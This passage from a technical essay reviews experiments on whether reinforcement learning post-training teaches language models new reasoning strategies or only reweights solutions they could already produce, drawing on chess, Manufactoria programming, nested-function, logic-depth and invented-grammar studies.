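Pass@1 kept rising over runs of 1,000 to 5,000 steps. In the smallest model, which had 20 million parameters, pass@16 rose quickly at first and then more slowly. In the larger models, it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL did.

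To find out what had changed, Shen and colleagues sampled 128 reasoning traces for each position and averaged the resulting move probabilities. They first tested whether RL had only sharpened the earlier model uniformly, which means raising every move's probability to the same power and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With a power of 2, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would become about 78%, 20% and 2%.

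The fitted power increased during training, so RL sharpened the model on average. But the fit was only moderate, and the best power varied considerably between positions. RL also changed the order of the moves, which a uniform power can't do. In some positions it raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, which Shen and colleagues call tail discovery.

On easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. Tail discovery was more common on hard puzzles, but so was the opposite, where the correct move stayed outside the top three and RL strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred. Gains on some puzzles and losses on others would explain why pass@16 barely changed.

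These results contradict the simplest version of selection, in which RL makes the model more confident in whatever it already preferred, but they are consistent with answer reweighting. The model could already produce a move with a probability of 4%, which would appear at least once in 16 attempts 48% of the time.

Making such moves more likely can still make full solutions much more likely. If a puzzle needs three correct moves in a row and the model gives each a 4% probability, it solves the puzzle about six times in 100,000 attempts, and its pass@1024 is about 6%. If RL raises each move to 30%, the success rate becomes 2.7% and pass@1024 is practically 100%. The same could happen with a long mathematical argument if the base model can ordinarily produce each step but almost never produces the full sequence. Whether to call the result a new ability or a reweighted one is partly a matter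 of definition.

### What follows from a rise in coverage

A clear rise at large k, like the one on BoxNet, shows that RL doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve as it makes the model more reliable. The trained model can also solve problems that the base model would miss under any realistic sampling budget, which is often what matters in practice. But the rise could still come from reweighting answers or selecting from a shared library of strategies, since both can make rare successes common.

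Likewise, a fall in coverage doesn't prove that RL only selects among methods the model already had. RL could teach a model a new method and still reduce coverage, if the model then used the new method on problems where the old one worked better.

Even if the base model never solves a problem in testing, RL may still be selecting solutions that the base model can already produce. If a model fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem, its success rate could still be as high as 0.29%, at the usual 95% level. At that rate, RL with 16 attempts per visit would find a first success after about 21 visits on average, well within an ordinary run. Smaller samples can easily mislead. When Du and colleagues tested the base model with 64 attempts, it solved every problem that had seemed newly solvable. Ruling out selection would require problems on which the base model's success rate is known to be far lower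 than 0.29%, or on which its failure has a known cause.

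## Can training reach problems the base model never solved?

In several controlled experiments, training taught models to solve problems the base model never solved, but seldom by rewarding only complete solutions to those problems. The successful runs gave partial credit, used easier related problems, or combined skills the model already had. Some problems stayed unsolved even with this help. Where training worked, much of the gain could still have come from many small steps of selecting among the model's own outputs.

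### Why a run with no successes stays flat

When every attempt at a problem in a GRPO group fails, the group provides no reward signal. If RL only selected answers to each problem separately, accuracy on that problem would stay at zero until an attempt succeeded by chance.

Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, give a formula for the average number of attempts that carry a signal when a model makes N attempts at a problem with success rate p:

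N × [1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N]

The part in brackets is the chance that a group contains both successes and failures. It is tiny for rare successes unless the group is very large:

| Success rate per attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 0.05% | 1% |

The researchers estimate that a problem with a 0.1% success rate may need 10,000 or more attempts per update for a stable signal. To avoid needing so many, they fine-tune the model on several worked solutions to each problem it cannot solve, some of them from a stronger model, and start RL on a problem once the success rate reaches 5%. On one set of combinatorics and probability problems, this raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 2.6% to 14.2%. GRPO reached 5.6% after fine-tuning on the same amount of data with one solution per problem.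 The method makes hard problems trainable, but the results don't isolate the effect of reward, because the worked solutions add new information.

### How small selections add up

Suppose a problem takes ten correct decisions in a row and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. The model would solve the problem once in ten billion attempts on average, so a realistic training run almost certainly wouldn't produce a success to reward.

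Now suppose that the training set also contains problems that need only the first decision, others that need the first two, and so on. RL on the one-decision problems raises the success rate from 10% to 95%. The two-decision problems then start at 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5%, instead of 1%. If RL brings each new decision to 95% in turn, the ten-decision problem starts at 6.3%, and a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 65% of the time. After training, the success rate on the ten-decision problem is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

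Each stage only strengthens something the model already does fairly often, but together the ten stages multiply the success rate by about six billion. The base model's coverage would have been zero at any practical number of attempts, so a many-sample test would classify the result as a new ability.

If training includes no problems of intermediate difficulty and gives no credit for partial success, the model never gets past the first stage. Developers also have to update the training set as the model improves. Microsoft filtered problems by pass rate for MAI-Thinking-1, which has this effect.

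### Partial credit and a sudden rise

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested such a path on problems that no model could have seen before. Their benchmark, DELTA, consists of families of programming problems. Fourteen families use rules from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers turned the game into their own small programming language, in which one kind of instruction removes tape from the front and another adds tape to the end. In the family called HAS, a program must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

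The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, had a pass@128 of 0% on HAS. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress on the 742 training problems.

Sun and colleagues then began training with a different reward, the share of tests that a program passed. This lets GRPO rank failures, since a program that passes six tests out of ten now scores higher than one that passes three. Partial credit stopped helping after about 100 steps, with the rate of complete solutions still below 1%. This may have been because crude programs can earn partial credit. For example, a program that accepts every robot passes every test in which acceptance is correct.

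The researchers then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, or roughly 346,000 attempts, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. A 14-billion-parameter model from another developer showed the same pattern on HAS.

Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term that originally meant sudden success on new problems long after a model had memorized its training set. They take it as evidence that RL can discover strategies the base model could not carry out. The shape of the curve doesn't establish this, because reinforcing a single rare strategy also produces a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. At a success rate of 0.1%, the flat stretch would have contained about 350 successes to reinforce. The comparison with ordinary GRPO is more informative, because the same model failed with one reward schedule and succeeded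 with another. The failure was therefore not a limit of the model.

Partial credit did not always work. On PREPEND, a harder family of Manufactoria problems, the share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, while the rate of complete solutions stayed at zero. Either the model lacked something it needed, or partly correct programs did not lead toward correct ones.

### Easier problems must have the right structure

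Sun and colleagues also trained the model to solve HAS problems without giving partial credit. They trained it first on basic Manufactoria problems, then on one of two families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model solved nearly all of HAS when the middle stage was REGEX, where programs check tapes for repeating patterns, but its accuracy stayed low when the middle stage was COMPR, where programs treat the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold.

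REGEX and HAS both involve finding patterns, which probably explains the difference and fits the theory of shared strategies. The result also shows why adding easier problems to a training set may not be enough to restart a stalled run.

### Learning to combine known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on combining skills in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of text, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict each function's output given the input string and the function's name, but not its code.

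The next stage used nested functions, as in func_16(func_15(x)), without showing their definitions. The researchers trained on combinations of one group of functions and tested on combinations of the others. They compared RL with repeated rounds of rejection fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate its own correct solutions:

| Training after the single-function stage | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
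|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on two functions | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs of nested functions also raised accuracy on four nested functions from about 1% to 15%. The model had never trained on three or four nested functions, so its improvement on them did not depend on first solving such a problem during training. This contradicts the version of the selection account in which the model learns each problem separately.

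The benefit extended to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic skills for both tasks, then used RL only on the string functions. The model solved 35% of three-number puzzles, compared with 17% without the RL. A model with the same string training but no basic Countdown skills failed completely. RL seems to have taught a general way of using skills, but it could not teach the basic Countdown skills that the second model lacked.

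The RL-trained model also outperformed the base model on the harder problems when both had many attempts. With five nested functions, its lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. With one or two functions, the lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues suggest that new skills don't show up in such tests when the base model can already solve most of the problems.

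But the base model in this experiment already solved about 5% of the three-function problems. Llama had also seen a lot of code in pretraining, and nested functions are common in code. Before RL on pairs, more than half of its failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the nesting altogether, which the fine-tuning on single functions may have encouraged. RL on pairs eliminated these errors, so it may have selected a way of handling nested functions that the model already had. The invented names rule out memorized answers, but they don't rule out this possibility.

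### Experiments in which RL did not teach combination

Ma and Anand (2026) found in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* that RL produced no two-step solutions after fine-tuning on single operations alone. Their programs were built from 119 basic operations on coloured grids, and they chose two-step test programs that no single operation could replace. Fine-tuning on 250 examples of such programs raised pass@64, the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, from 0% to 33.6% on new two-step problems. RL after this fine-tuning added 2.1 points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more. Performance on three-step and four-step problems stayed flat.

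*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar contrast in arithmetic. When the fine-tuning data included two-part problems, RL extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4B model solved 69% of unseen three-part mathematics problems after RL on two-part problems, compared with 40% after RL on ordinary problems.

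The starting success rate may explain much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues' model sometimes combined functions correctly before RL, so there was something to reward. Ma and Anand's single-operation model apparently never did, and the lack of reward would produce a flat line. If so, the two sets of results are compatible, because RL can extend a model's ability to combine functions once it succeeds at least occasionally, but has trouble producing the first success.

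The type of task matters too. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained by RL on two separate mathematical skills usually failed when a problem needed both. Sun and colleagues had more success with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on separate features such as gravity and moving containers, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of them, compared with almost none before. They suggest that code is easier to combine because a programmer can merge two modules without inventing a new line of reasoning. In both studies, accuracy was near zero on problems that called for a qualitatively different strategy.

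A developer who wants a model to combine skills should therefore train it on problems that require several skills at once. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends this and finds that it also improves the individual skills.

### What each extra level of reasoning costs

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how the amount of RL grows with the length of the reasoning a problem needs. Their ScaleLogic problems give the model a list of facts and rules and four possible conclusions, only one of which follows. The depth D is the number of levels in the proof. For each depth, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B until it reached 90% accuracy on new problems and counted the steps, T. The results closely followed a power law:

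T = a × D^γ

Here a is a constant, and γ sets how fast the cost rises. It was 1.05 when the rules contained only "if" and "then", and 2.60 when they also contained "and", "not", "or" and "for all". The choice of training problems changed it as well. The last two columns follow from the exponents by arithmetic:

| Rules and training problems | γ | Cost of doubling the depth | Increase in depth from ten times the steps |
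|---|---|---|---|
| "If–then" only, mixed depths | 1.05 | 2.1 times | 9.0 times |
| With "and", gradually increasing depth | 1.33 | 2.5 times | 5.6 times |
| With "and", mixed depths | 1.70 | 3.2 times | 3.9 times |
| With "and", greatest depth only | 2.36 | 5.1 times | 2.7 times |
| All five kinds of rule, mixed depths | 2.60 | 6.1 times | 2.4 times |

Under a power law, the training required rises with proof depth but stays finite at every depth, whereas at a true ceiling it would become infinite at some particular depth. The power law also fitted better than an exponential, under which each additional level would multiply the training required by a fixed factor. But the deepest proofs in these experiments had at most a few dozen levels, and no fitted formula can exclude a ceiling beyond the measured range.

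Training compute also grows faster with proof depth than the exponents indicate, because they count only training steps. Deeper proofs usually need longer answers, so each step uses more compute. If answer length grew in proportion to depth, an exponent of 2.60 in training steps would become about 3.60 in generated tokens.

Each trained model still had a limit. With the richest set of rules, accuracy fell to chance at about three times the training depth. Further training on deeper problems raised the limit. Wang and colleagues conclude that weakness in long reasoning is not inherent to the architecture, which is fair for the depths they tested.

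However, ScaleLogic provides little evidence about training that starts from a zero success rate. Its problems have four options, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and 16 guesses all fail only 1% of the time. The model therefore received rewards from the first step, even on the deepest problems. Where guessing almost never works, training on the hardest problems alone could fail completely instead of just requiring more training.

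A problem's difficulty depends on the shape of its solution as well as its depth. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, followed models learning Countdown and sorted solutions by the shape of the calculation. The models mastered calculations that split evenly into parts before they mastered long, lopsided ones. They remained unreliable on some lopsided shapes even when they were reliable on others of the same depth. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that RL made models consider more alternatives at each point but hardly look further ahead, and lines of more than five moves remained difficult.

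### What zero successes can prove

If a model fails all n independent attempts at a problem, its success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level (the exact bound is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05). After 128 failures, the rate could still be 2.3%, and after 1,024 failures, it could be 0.29%. Ruling out a success rate of one in a million would take about three million failed attempts per problem.

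Pooling attempts across problems gives a tighter upper limit on the average success rate. If the DELTA result covers 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems, that average was probably below 0.023%, though individual problems could have much higher rates. Even at 0.023%, a run with as many rollouts as R1-Zero's would produce more than a thousand successes.

Instead of sampling, researchers can calculate the probability that the base model gives to a particular solution, token by token. This works even for probabilities far too small to detect by sampling. But a problem usually has many correct solutions, and the calculation covers only the ones researchers check.

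Researchers can better rule out that a solution was merely rare by learning why the base model fails than by drawing more samples. Invented rules, like those of Manufactoria or "func_16", ensure that the pretraining text did not contain the answers, but the model may still have learned general habits from other text, such as working through nested functions. Controlled pretraining can exclude those habits too, because the researchers choose all the pretraining text.

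### An experiment with known pretraining data

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on an invented grammar. Its pretraining text consisted entirely of chains of single rewriting steps, such as replacing "dff" with "b". In the RL stage, the model received a long string and earned a reward if it reduced it to the correct symbol within 256 tokens.

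Solutions written one step at a time fit within the limit only on the easiest problems, so the model needed shortcuts for harder ones. For example, if the grammar turns "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", a valid shortcut turns "bae" directly into "a". The pretraining data contained no shortcuts.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 62.5% of the problems at the easiest of five levels, 6.25% at the third level and none at the two hardest. After RL on the three easier levels, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. "Bae" shortcuts began to spread around iteration 5,000 and became more common than single steps around iteration 12,500. The late gains therefore came from a change of method that a test earlier in the run would have missed.

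Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off. It also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method treats failures. GRPO encourages a kind of step if it is more common in successful attempts than in failed ones. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in 2 of the 4 successes (50%) and 9 of the 12 failures (75%). GRPO discourages the step because it is more common in the failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model only on the successes, so the model learns to copy the step from the two that contain it.

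RL still built the new procedures from sequences familiar from pretraining. When the pretraining text rarely showed several reducing steps in a row, shortcuts never became reliable, even if individual reducing steps were just as common overall.

This is strong evidence against the claim that RL only reweights complete solutions that the base model can realistically produce. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that RL works by selecting from what the model happens to produce. The base model gave each shortcut some small probability, and RL could reinforce a shortcut only after the model had produced it, perhaps by mistake. Repeating this process could have built up the full set of shortcuts. The hardest problems were also hard partly because of the token limit, and with more tokens the base model might have solved some of them one step at a time.

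The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They replaced the names of the logical operations with unfamiliar symbols and fine-tuned the model only on single simplifications. On four sets of 40 circuits that were too long to solve one step at a time, the RL model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts, while the fine-tuned model rarely solved any in 1,024. On 7 of 9 circuits, the RL model also produced a correct shortcut that training had never required. However, the underlying logical identities probably appeared in Qwen3-4B's pretraining data, so this result is weaker evidence of novelty than the result with the invented grammar.

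Discoveries by commercial models are even harder to interpret. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes an algorithm for a famous logic problem that many computer scientists had believed to require exponential time. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. The result was new, so the model was not repeating a known solution, but it doesn't show how much came from RL rather than from pretraining or from search while the model was working. Finding out would require comparing the model with its version before RL. Prompting can matter too. For a separate result about the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic reports that Claude was sceptical at first and reached it after some encouraging prompts.
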